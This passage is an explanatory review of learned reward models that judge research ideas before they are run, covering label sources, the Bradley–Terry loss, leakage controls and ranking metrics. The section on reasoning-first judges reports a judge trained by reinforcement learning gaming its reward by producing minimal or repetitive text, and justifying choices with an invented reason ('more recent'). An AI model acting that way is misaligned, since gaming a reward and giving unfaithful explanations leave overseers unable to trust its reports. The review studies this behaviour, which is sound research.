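# Learned reward models as judges of research ideas: how well their rankings carry over to new proposers and datasets

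## What a learned judge of research ideas does

A learned judge of research ideas is a reward model (a machine-learning model that scores text) trained on ideas whose results researchers already know. It is meant to rank new ideas before anyone spends time or computing power testing them. Most work on such judges concerns machine learning itself, where an idea might be a new training method or a change to a model's architecture. An experiment in this field usually produces a number that can be used to compare two ideas.

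Such judges are needed because language models can write hundreds of candidate methods for a single research goal, but testing one often means training another model. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the time for one test, training a fairly small language model of 486 million parameters, at about 45 hours on a high-end graphics processor (GPU). They wanted to teach a language model to make better proposals by trial and error, but running every proposal in a typical setup would have taken 25,600 tests and cost more than $16 million. The 2,653 completed experiments that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew on in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* took 171,862 GPU-hours, or about 65 GPU-hours each.

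Better coding agents speed up the programming but not the training runs, so the problem remains. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automated research, concludes that the ability to carry out experiments is improving faster than the ability to judge which ones are worth running.

### From proposal to measured score

A candidate is a proposed idea to be ranked. It can be a whole method, an edit to a program, or a single component that can be swapped while everything else stays the same. The proposer, a person or a language model, writes the candidate. The executor, a person or an automated agent, turns it into working code and runs the experiment. The judge ranks the candidates and determines which ones reach the executor.

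A loss function is a formula that measures how wrong a model's output is, and training adjusts the model to reduce that number. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose new loss functions for preference optimization, a stage of training in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Each proposal was written as code and used to train a model, whose measured performance was included in the next prompt. The best loss function found this way blends two familiar ones, the logistic and the exponential loss. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a similar loop for reinforcement learning that searches over several mechanisms, including loss design.

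Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop at scale in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. In one example, the task was to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within a fixed time. The baseline, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO, reached 48.0% accuracy. The proposer, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, suggested removing from the GRPO objective both the reweighting that corrects for samples from an earlier version of the model and the clipping rule that limits each update.

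The executor received this as plain text. Its first stage used the same language model to sample ten versions of the code change in parallel. It allowed up to two rounds of repair for versions that did not fit the existing program, and passed on the first that did. A scheduler then found free GPUs, a worker ran the training, and the accuracy became the candidate's score. In this setup the simpler objective beat the standard one, and it reached 69.4% accuracy with careful tuning.

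There was no judge in that loop, so every candidate went to the executor. A judge would have scored the text first and let only the most promising candidates through to the coding stage. Its input at that point differs from system to system:

- Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, supply the research goal and a description of each of two ideas, along with summaries of related older papers. They instruct the model that writes the descriptions to leave out any results.
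- Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, also take out author names, model names and years.
- Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, provide much more: the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact code change.

None of these inputs contains the candidate's own result. The saving comes from skipping the training run that would produce it.

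This arrangement assumes that a text leads to roughly the same result whoever implements it. That seems to hold for most ideas. Bansal and colleagues had two language models implement their own and each other's ideas, and for 58 of 66 ideas the two scores were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. Most of the other eight either left choices open or had a run that failed under one of the models. Failed runs can be common, though. In a study by Si and colleagues, the share of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas for the mathematics task that ran to a valid result fell from 84% to 42% when GPT-5 took over the implementation. A low score may therefore be due to poor implementation rather than the idea itself.

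### Learned and prompted judges

The simplest kind of reward model reads the text of each idea, gives it a numerical score, and ranks ideas by score, highest first. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge of this type. It scores a summary of each idea in five fields (title, research question, motivations, methods, experiment plan), so ranking a hundred ideas takes a hundred evaluations. Other judges compare two ideas at a time and return the likely winner, so ranking a large pool takes many comparisons or a knockout tournament.

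A learned judge is a model that its developers trained on candidates of known quality. A prompted judge is a general language model that someone asks which idea will do better, without such training. Learned judges can be much more accurate. In tests by Wen and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of past ideas raised its accuracy on later papers from 51.9% to 77%. They counted a pair as correct only when the model picked the right idea in both orders of presentation. Mule and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reached 77.1%, against 61.1% for a prompted GPT-5.

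Those prompted models are now old, and newer ones have some skill at the task without special training. Bansal and colleagues collected 288 ideas that language models had written and then run on eight data-science tasks. The best of five prompted judges, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes and correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen for 82% of ideas. The 82% figure probably overstates the judges' skill a little, because the experimenters had asked for half the ideas to make the score worse. In an ordinary pool, every idea is meant to improve the score, so telling them apart is likely to be harder. Prompted judges are still the right comparison for a learned one, since they need no additional training.

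In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a prompted judge in a research agent. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs. The judge, which could see earlier attempts and their scores, compared the candidates in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. Across 20 machine-learning tasks, the average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result, and the agent took roughly 15 hours to reach the score that had taken it 24 hours without the judge. An idealised version scored 0.748 by running all 15 candidates and keeping the one with the best validation score, with only that candidate's run counting toward the time limit. The judge therefore achieved about two-fifths of the gain from perfect selection by validation score.

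Some systems fall between the two types. Lin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both put records of real experiments into a language model's prompt, which gives it evidence about outcomes without changing its parameters. In five research settings, these records raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A learned judge learns to predict what its training labels measure, and different labels for "quality" measure different things. IdeaReward was trained on peer reviews, citation counts and synthetic comparisons, so its scores reflect how ideas are received more than how they perform when tested. *HARPA* (Vasu, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) trained on proposals that an automated agent had executed. Its labels record whether the experiment ran faithfully and without errors, so a proposal can get a good label even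 if it turns out to be useless.

### Why a plausible description is weak evidence

Training a judge on results is necessary only if expert readers cannot tell good ideas from bad by their descriptions. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the most direct test of whether they can. This randomised study carried out ideas from an earlier experiment, in which expert reviewers had rated proposals from a language-model agent as more novel than proposals from human researchers.

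The investigators recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from their preferred topics. Nineteen ideas came from human experts and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All concerned new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as factuality, coding and bias. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each delivered code and a short paper. They could change experimental details such as datasets or baselines but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. Each project received four or five reviews. The table gives mean scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

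| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before execution | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after execution | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, before execution | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after execution | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas above the human ideas on all four measures before seeing results, and below them afterwards. The AI ideas' expected effectiveness fell by almost two points, while that of the human ideas barely changed. On all four measures, the AI ideas' scores fell by a statistically significantly larger amount than the human ideas' scores. The human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that the human ideas were better.

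The order of ideas within each group matters more for a judge, and there scores before execution hardly predicted scores after it. For the AI ideas, the rank correlation was 0.11 on effectiveness, −0.09 overall and −0.39 on excitement. For the human ideas, the overall correlation was 0.12. With about twenty ideas per group, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.4 to be distinguishable from zero, so the comparison could have missed a modest link but probably not a strong one.

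A possible reason, based on the written reviews, is that before execution reviewers often assumed the method would work and considered how interesting it would be if it did. After execution, almost all of them discussed the actual performance, and they noticed missing baselines and high compute requirements that they had not thought of when reading the proposals. Changes made during execution explain little. Executors replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one in six AI ideas, but the result holds when those six are excluded.

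The study covers one kind of idea and one proposer that is now several generations old. Its final scores are still reviewers' opinions, though the reviewers were judging real results. Evaluating 43 ideas took more than 4,400 hours of expert labour, and Si and colleagues suggest training "proxy reward models" on past results to avoid that labour.

Descriptions of research ideas seem to hold some information about results that a trained model can use but experts do not reliably extract. Wen and colleagues asked experts to judge 45 pairs of language-processing ideas, taking the majority vote of five experts on each pair. The experts picked the better idea in 22 pairs, and the trained system did so in 29. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with those of larger tests.

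### Ideas that do not exist yet

Developers train a judge on completed experiments and want to use it on ideas that nobody has written yet. Those ideas will often come from a newer language model than any in the training data, or concern a different dataset. The source of a set of labelled candidates is its proposer, its dataset or task, and its labelling method. If any of these changes, a pattern that the judge's scores depended on may no longer hold.

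Wang and colleagues report a case where a forecast failed on a new training setup. They used a simple statistical predictor that looks up the most similar past changes. In records from four other setups, changes resembling one variant of Muon, an optimizer (a rule for updating a model's parameters during training), had mostly helped. The predictor therefore forecast that the variant would improve a fifth setup, Nanochat, by 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant increased the error by 0.036 bits per byte.

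The proposer can change within a single project. Lin and colleagues trained a proposer on the scores of a frozen language model whose prompt held 100 old experimental records. Early in training, this judge ordered 72% of candidate pairs correctly. By step 128 the proposer was writing different proposals, and the judge's accuracy had fallen to 37%, which is below chance. A second version, whose records were refreshed four times with results from the proposer's latest candidates, was still at 61%. Neither judge was trained on outcomes, so these figures do not apply directly to learned judges, but a learned judge that stays fixed while its proposer changes could lose accuracy in the same way.

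A judge that correctly orders 77% of pairs from published papers might do nearly as well on next year's machine-written loss functions, or no better than chance. The judge's practical value depends on cross-source transfer, which is how much of its ranking ability remains on candidates from a source that was not in its training data.

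## Getting labels and training the judge

What a judge learns depends on its labels, and labels that are easier to get tend to measure an idea's experimental performance less directly. Developers can choose from six kinds of labels.

| Label | Cost | Main noise | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs | Hours of computing per candidate | Faulty code, chance variation between runs | Performance of one implementation on one task |
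| Published result tables | Extraction from papers | Poorly tuned baselines, extraction errors | Performance in the authors' own comparison |
| Leaderboards | Extraction from a website and linked papers | Different set-ups in different papers | Standing on one benchmark |
| Peer review | Almost nothing where reviews are public | Disagreement between reviewers | Opinion of a finished paper |
| Citations | Almost nothing, after a wait of months or years | Fame, topic, timing | Attention from other researchers |
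| Expert choice | Minutes of expert time per pair | Disagreement, untested appeal | Opinion of a proposal |

The first three are executed labels, which come from measured experimental results. Only fresh runs let developers choose the candidates and keep everything else fixed. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, started from 1,329 working programs that two automated agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks, where one run can take up to nine hours. They kept 895 varied programs and compared those written for the same task, which gave 18,438 labelled pairs. They offer the pairs as training data for reward models, but their own tests used only prompted judges.

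New runs take much more compute when the candidates are training methods for language models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a set-up in which each idea for the first stage of training used eight GPUs, and one batch of ideas needed 1,024 GPUs in parallel. Ideas whose code failed scored zero, so a judge trained on these labels would learn partly which ideas are easy to program.

Published tables are a cheap source of labels because the runs are already paid for, but the people who ran them usually favoured one of the methods. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested ten alternatives to AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. Earlier papers had claimed that such alternatives train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Against a carefully tuned AdamW, the speedup never exceeded 1.4 times, and it shrank to about 1.1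 times for models of 1.2 billion parameters. In one widely used recipe, adjusting AdamW's learning rate alone doubled its speed. The best new optimizers still beat AdamW, so many labels from those papers would be correct. But when the true gap is small, the label may depend on which method was tuned more carefully.

Peer reviews and citations measure how other researchers received the work. At the NeurIPS 2021 machine-learning conference, two independent committees judged the same 882 submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, found that the committees disagreed on acceptance for 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. For a label that ranks an accepted paper above a rejected one, these rates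 suggest that a second committee would give both papers the same decision about half the time. When its decisions on the two papers differed, they would match the label's order in about 85% of cases.

Citations provide far more labels. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching each pair by field and publication date so that a paper doesn't win just because it is older or from a busier field. The labels still measure attention, which a paper can attract through a useful dataset or a famous group regardless of how well its method performs.

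Expert readers seem to predict reception much better than experimental results. Xin and colleagues had two researchers rank anonymised summaries of ideas in 200 comparisons, and the researchers' top choice matched the one implied by reviews or citations in 84.5% of cases. Wen and colleagues asked experts to predict measured performance, and the experts did no better than chance. The two studies used different people and ideas, and Wen and colleagues chose pairs from a few specialised topics, so the size of the difference means little. Still, it would be risky to use a judge trained on reception to predict experimental results.

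### Pairs from within one paper

Wen and colleagues turned conference papers into training data in five steps:

1. They collected papers from ten conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics, and used language models to discard those without a method to test.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted each paper's research goal, the methods it compared and their results, and then wrote a summary of each method. For a baseline, it worked from the paper that had introduced the method, because later papers often describe their competitors briefly and sometimes unfairly.
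3. They paired methods only if the same paper reported both. Two papers may differ in data preparation or in the number of parameters they train, and such differences could decide the winner.
4. Each benchmark counted as one vote. A method that won on four of five benchmarks won the pair. They dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks.
5. They split the pairs by date. Every test pair contains at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the point where the knowledge of their base model, GPT-4.1, ends.

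This gave 6,000 training pairs and 1,585 test pairs. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers. The most common mistake was reading a measure backwards, such as treating a higher error as better. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. Nobody checked the training pairs, so their error rate is probably at least 11%. The vote also discards the size of each win, so a method that wins narrowly on three benchmarks and loses badly on two still counts as better.

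A search agent finds older papers, and the judge receives summaries of them. For GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), summaries of whole papers raised accuracy from 42.0% to 53.0% on 600 test pairs, while abstracts alone lowered it to 38.8%. On the full test set, where a pair counted as correct only if the model got it right in both orders, GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% without fine-tuning (51.9% elsewhere in the same paper) and 77.0% with it.

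On the 45 pairs that experts also judged, the system was correct 64.4% of the time and the experts' majority vote 48.9%. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, raised the human score to 60.0%. The system's advantage over typical experts is therefore clearer than its advantage over the best ones.

The base model also matters. The same training raised GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the judge needs both general reasoning ability and recent knowledge of the field.

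### Pairs from leaderboards

A majority vote can hide that a method does well on one benchmark and fails on another. Mule and colleagues wanted predictions for individual benchmarks, so they started from leaderboards, which rank methods by their results on one dataset. They collected 1,918 language-processing leaderboards from the website Papers with Code shortly before it closed. The entries often linked to a paper that had only rerun someone else's method, so they used a language model to trace each method to the paper that introduced it. Two experts checked the uncertain cases.

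To compare gaps across benchmarks, they rescaled each measure so that the worst entry on a leaderboard scores 0 and the best scores 1. If accuracies run from 60% to 90%, a method with 84% gets (84 − 60) / 30 = 0.8, and one with 75% gets 0.5. They then divided the difference between the two methods' scores by the standard deviation of all scores on that leaderboard. In this example the difference is 0.3, so if the standard deviation is also 0.3, the methods are one standard deviation apart.

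Hard pairs are about one standard deviation apart, medium pairs about two, and easy pairs about three, each give or take 0.2. Pairs outside these ranges are excluded, so the test set contains no near-ties, though a pool of similar proposals from one language model may consist largely of them.

The final dataset has 11,488 pairs, 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. No idea appears in both sets, but the sets cover the same years and can share leaderboards. A judge can therefore learn what tends to work on a particular benchmark and apply it to new ideas for the same benchmark. The dataset also carries a risk that Wen and colleagues avoided, since two entries on a leaderboard may come from papers with quite different set-ups.

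Under the same scoring, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, reached 77.1% and GPT-5 reached 61.1%. Giving GPT-5 three solved examples did not help. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did better when the gap was wider, scoring 70.9% on hard pairs and about 85% on the others. GPT-5 scored 61.9% on hard pairs and only 56.0% on easy ones, although there were just 91 easy pairs. The two 77% results come from different test sets, so they do not show that Qwen3-8B is as good a judge as the fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

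### Pairs from reviews, citations and synthetic contrasts

Xin and colleagues trained their judge, IdeaReward, on 19,670 pairs, none of them labeled by executing the ideas. Each of the 8,697 pairs in the largest group contains an accepted submission and a rejected one from the same conference and research area. Another 5,487 pairs compare the citations of papers on similar subjects that appeared within the same three months.

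The remaining 5,486 pairs are synthetic:

- In 1,736 pairs, a language model compared the two ideas and chose the winner.
- In 1,272 pairs, the losing idea is a version that a language model had deliberately made less novel, feasible, significant or clear.
- In 1,271 pairs, the winner is the idea from the stronger of two language models.
- In 826 pairs, the winner is a human idea and the loser a machine-written one.
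- In 381 pairs, language models reworded both ideas from an existing human pair, and the label stayed the same.

In the third and fourth groups, the labels are based on who wrote each idea, and nobody compared the contents. These groups make up about a tenth of the training data. Training on them may teach the judge something about quality, since stronger models probably write better ideas on average, but it also rewards the judge for recognising an author's style.

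The test set used later papers and stricter rules. The average review scores of an accepted and a rejected paper had to differ by at least 0.5 points, while the training pairs needed no such gap. In citation pairs, the winner needed at least twice the loser's citation rate. The better version of IdeaReward ordered 67.8% of review pairs and 72.4% of citation pairs correctly (chance is 50%). The best of 23 other evaluators reached 62.8% and 60.6%. These figures measure agreement with reviewers and citing authors. They count each pair once, so they are not comparable with the two 77% results.

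### The Bradley–Terry loss

IdeaReward gives each idea a single number, but its training data contain only winners and losers. The Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, connects the two. It assigns each idea a positive strength and assumes that A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A neural network's score r can be any number, positive or negative, so the model sets a = exp(r(A)) and b = exp(r(B)). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives

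P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It equals 0.5 when the scores are the same and approaches 1 as A moves ahead. If the pairs are independent, the probability of all the training labels together is the product of these terms. Training looks for the scores that make this product as large as possible, which is the same as making the average of the following loss as small as possible:

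loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

Suppose the judge gives the winner 1.2 and the loser 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the label were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The size of the loss's slope with respect to each score is 1 minus the predicted probability, here 0.31, and training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. A step of half that size changes the scores to 1.355 and 0.245, which raises the probability to 0.75 and lowers the loss to 0.28. In practice, the step changes the network's parameters, so the scores of similar ideas change too.

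Confident mistakes affect training much more than pairs the judge already orders correctly with confidence. Wrong labels are harmful because they make correct, confident predictions count as confident mistakes. They also limit how confident the judge should become. If 11% of the labels for a certain kind of pair are wrong, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of the correct order is 0.89, which corresponds to a score difference of about 2.1.

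Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Each of IdeaReward's review pairs comes from a single conference and research area, so the pairs give no direct evidence about how a robotics idea should score against one on language models.

Developers could instead train a judge to predict the measured result. *Latent Heuristic Search* (2026), which trains a similar scorer to guide a search over programs, rejects this because measurements are noisy and their scale varies from problem to problem. It trains on pairs, using a loss of the same form as the one above. Pairing also multiplies the training examples, since 100 tested candidates on one task give up to 4,950 pairs. But these pairs all rest on the same 100 measurements, and one bad run can affect 99 pairs. The 18,438 pairs by Zheng and colleagues therefore provide much less evidence than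 18,438 independent comparisons would.

### Scoring one idea or reading two

The judges built by Wen and colleagues and by Mule and colleagues read both ideas in one prompt and output a label for the winner. Training raises the probability of the correct label, again by minimizing its negative logarithm, but the preference no longer has to be a difference between two separate scores.

A judge that is given both ideas together can compare their details directly, such as whether one method fixes a weakness in the other. But it can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is impossible when each idea gets a single score, and its answer may depend on which idea comes first. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B chose the same winner in both orders for only 29% of the test pairs. Mule and colleagues included every training pair in both orders, and the fine-tuned judge was consistent on 94%.

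Comparing every pair among 100 ideas takes 4,950 judgments, or 9,900 if each pair is judged in both orders. Tong and colleagues do this on a small scale when they train a proposer. Their judge compares every pair of ideas in a group, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. *RRC* (2026) also builds rewards from rankings, on the grounds that models that reason before judging are better at ranking answers than at scoring them numerically.

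None of these studies trained both designs on the same research ideas and labels, so it is unclear which is more accurate. For a large pool, a team could shortlist ideas with a judge that scores them one at a time, which takes much less compute, and then rank the shortlist with a pairwise judge.

### Labels alone or reasoning first

Teaching a judge to reason before it chooses has so far lowered its accuracy, though a judge that explains its choice would be easier to check. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write several chains of reasoning for each training pair, discarded those that led to the wrong answer, and fine-tuned on the rest. The resulting model was 48.0% accurate, compared with 77.0% for one fine-tuned on labels alone. This is probably because the untuned model was so unreliable that much of the reasoning behind its correct answers was unsound.

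Mule and colleagues tried explanations from better sources. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 170 pairs for which a paper explained why one method had won, and it reached 37.5% accuracy. They then used reinforcement learning, having the model write its own reasoning and rewarding it when the final label was correct. Accuracy rose to 71.4%, still about six points below the version trained on labels alone. Starting from GPT-5's explanations gave 68.9%.

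Even a fluent explanation from such a judge is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. When the team skipped the first stage and used only reinforcement learning, accuracy reached 72.7%, but partway through training the model stopped explaining its choices and produced only the few words needed for the reward. After the team added a penalty for short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another version justified its choices by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

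Tong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, on their much larger set of citation pairs. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7% on pairs from the same collection, about the same as a prompted GPT-5.4 (81.6%). They did not report a version trained on labels alone, so this result shows that a reasoning judge can learn from citations, but not whether the reasoning helped.

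### Keeping the answer out of the input

A high score means little if the judge has already seen the result. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leaks through the input from leaks through the model's parameters, which may retain the answer from earlier training. Removing later documents from the input stops only the first kind. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information can leak in many ways, which makes reported accuracy hard to trust.

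Wen and colleagues guarded against both. They kept results out of the summaries, removed dates, and limited the search agent to papers from before June 2024. Because each test pair includes an idea from after GPT-4.1's cutoff, the comparison should not have been in the model's original training data. That data may well have covered the older method in the pair, but a researcher making the same prediction would also know about that method.

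The leaderboard pipeline controls the input about as carefully, and the team checked the test descriptions by hand for results that had been left in. It is harder to rule out that the results were in Qwen3's pretraining data, because the test ideas come from the same years as the training ideas and Qwen3's training cutoff is not public.

The untuned model may have had relevant knowledge that fine-tuning taught it to use. Most of its errors came from changing its answer with the order of the ideas, and on the pairs where it was consistent, it was right 69% of the time. This weakens Mule and colleagues' argument that the untuned model would have done better if it had memorised the results. Their tests on later papers bear more directly on memorisation.

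For IdeaReward, a language model extracts each idea from its paper and rewrites it as a proposal, in phrases such as "the study would test". Automatic checks look for leftover names, reported results and changes of meaning. Every test idea goes through this process, but only half of the training pairs drawn from papers do, so that the judge also sees ordinary method names. No paper supplies ideas to both the training and test sets. For evaluators that search the web, the cutoff is the day before the earliest paper in the comparison appeared.

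The test papers date from 2025 and 2026. One version of IdeaReward uses Llama 3.1, which has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and it scores within about two points of the Qwen3 version on both reviews and citations. IdeaReward's accuracy is therefore unlikely to come from memorised outcomes.

None of these controls can remove the hindsight in a finished paper. Researchers change a method when early experiments fail, drop parts that do not help, and choose the benchmarks they report. Even a summary without numbers describes the method after these changes, whereas a new proposal describes a method before anyone has tried it.

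## Measuring how well the judge ranks ideas

Published accuracy figures for judges use different scales. A judge with no skill would score about 50% by the method Xin and colleagues used, but could score 25% or less by the method that Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues used. Other studies report correlations. The table lists the usual measures.

| Measure | Question | Score with no skill |
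|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | How often does the judge put two ideas in the right order? | 50% |
| Order-consistent accuracy | How often is it right whichever idea comes first? | 25% for independent random answers, otherwise 0% to 50% |
| Kendall's tau | By how much do correctly ordered pairs outnumber wrongly ordered ones? | 0 |
| Spearman's rho | How close is each idea to its proper place in the ranking? | 0 |
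| R² | How much of the variation in results do the scores account for? | About 0 |
| Top-1 accuracy | How often is the judge's first choice the best idea in the group? | 1/n for n ideas |

### Pair accuracy and Kendall's tau

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better idea gets the higher score. If the judge gives both ideas the same score, the pair counts as half right, which is what a coin flip would earn on average. With C pairs in the right order, D in the wrong order and T tied by the judge,

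pair accuracy = (C + T/2) / (C + D + T)

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy this way for reward models in general, and Xin and colleagues apply the same definition to research ideas.

*Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) defines Kendall's tau as the probability that two rankings agree on a random pair minus the probability that they disagree. With the same counts, tau is (C − D) / (C + D + T), which equals 2 × pair accuracy − 1, so an accuracy of 77% is a tau of 0.54. Tau contains no more information than pair accuracy, but on its scale guessing is 0 and a fully reversed ranking is −1.

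This assumes that no two ideas have the same true result, but they can, for example when both runs fail and score zero. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) studied this problem in machine translation, where researchers check automatic quality scores against human ratings. Suppose six translations have human ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which orders the nine untied pairs correctly but gives different scores to the translations in the six tied pairs. A common version of tau is almost the same for both metrics, at 0.78 and 0.77. If correctly predicted ties are counted as successes, the metrics get 93% and 60% of pairs right. Breaking a true tie does no harm when choosing which idea to run, so it seems reasonable to leave truly tied pairs out.

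Ties in the judge's own scores cause more trouble. If a judge gives every idea in a group the same score, the group's correlation is undefined, and researchers usually drop the group from the average. Deutsch and colleagues found that rounding one metric's scores into a few wide bands raised its average correlation by a large margin, because the hardest groups were dropped. This could easily happen by accident with a language model that rates ideas from 1 to 10. In the translation data, GPT-4's ratings tied on 47% to 70% of pairs, while metrics that output decimals tied on about 1% or less. Pair accuracy with half credit for ties avoids the problem because it counts every pair.

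### Why 50% is not always chance

Order-consistent accuracy counts a pair only if a judge that reads two ideas together picks the right one in both orders. Three judges with no skill at all get very different scores:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Changes its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin each time | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the idea shown first | 0% | 0% | 100% |
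| Always picks the title that comes first in the alphabet | 50% | 50% | 0% |

All three have a pair accuracy of 50% if each order counts as a separate answer. In the first column, 50% is chance level only for a judge that never changes its answer when the order is swapped.

Wen and colleagues score judges this way, so their description of scores near 50% as no better than random guessing is too harsh. Pair accuracy averaged over the two orders equals the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the share where the answer changes, so GPT-4.1's score of 51.4% could correspond to an averaged accuracy anywhere from 51.4% to 75.7%. If it changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, for example, it was right on 64% of the others. A 50% chance level would also mean that GPT-4.1 was reliably worse than random guessing without retrieved papers, since it scored 42.0% on 600 pairs. It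 is much more likely that the model often changed its answer.

Mule and colleagues put the score for random guessing at 25%, but a judge can score well below that without being systematically wrong. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 20.1% on their main test and 3.6% on pairs from outside language processing, because its answers depended mostly on the position of the ideas in each pair.

The chance level also matters when comparing judges with people. The experts recruited by Wen and colleagues saw each pair once, so guessing would have given them 50%. The researchers' system was scored as correct only if it was right in both orders, so its lead of 64.4% to 48.9% if anything understates its advantage over the experts.

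IdeaReward scores each idea separately, so the order of presentation cannot affect it and the two measures are equal. For judges that compare ideas directly, researchers should also report the share of consistent answers. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was right in both orders on 77.1% of pairs. Mule and colleagues report that their trained models were consistent on more than 85% of pairs, so Qwen3-8B's pair accuracy is between 77% and 85%.

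### Places, sizes and first choices

Spearman's rho compares each idea's place in the judge's ranking with its place in the true one. If d is the difference between the two places and n is the number of ideas, then without ties

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Because d is squared, one large misplacement lowers rho more than several small ones. Rho is usually further from zero than tau for the same judge, so a rho of 0.5 in one study and a tau of 0.5 in another do not indicate equal skill.

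Neither measure accounts for how much better one idea is than another, so Bansal and colleagues preferred R². They asked language models to predict the change in score from each idea, fitted a straight line to the predicted and actual changes, and calculated how closely the points followed it. R² calculated this way is the square of the Pearson correlation, r. Reporting r is safer because squaring removes the sign, so a judge whose predictions are perfectly negatively correlated with the actual changes (r = −1) also gets an R² of 1.

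A judge can have a high R² and still predict gains of the wrong size. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest R² in that study, 0.49, but an actual gain of two standard deviations corresponded to a predicted gain of only about 1.2. This doesn't affect the ranking, though it would matter to a team deciding whether an idea is worth the cost of a run.

Top-1 accuracy, the share of groups in which a judge picks the best idea, is the measure closest to selecting one idea from many. Xin and colleagues tested it on groups of four ideas, where chance is 25%. The better version of IdeaReward picked the best idea in 41.4% of groups ranked by peer review and 41.5% of those ranked by citations. A judge can order pairs better than chance and still be no better than chance at finding the best idea. On the peer-review groups, a prompted DeepSeek-v4-pro ordered 55.1% of pairs correctly but found the best idea only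 24.9% of the time. Most of the evaluators could tell very weak submissions from the rest but had trouble separating the stronger ones, which makes them of little use for picking the best idea.

Top-1 accuracy gives no credit when the judge picks an idea almost as good as the best one, so it should appear alongside the average true quality of the ideas the judge selects.

### One judge, two proposers

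A judge's score can depend heavily on which ideas researchers compare with each other. Suppose that two proposers each write three ideas:

| Idea | True score | Judge's score | True place | Judge's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 6 | 4 |
| A2 | 0.62 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| A3 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 4 | 6 |
| B1 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| B2 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| B3 | 0.74 | 0.7 | 1 | 3 |

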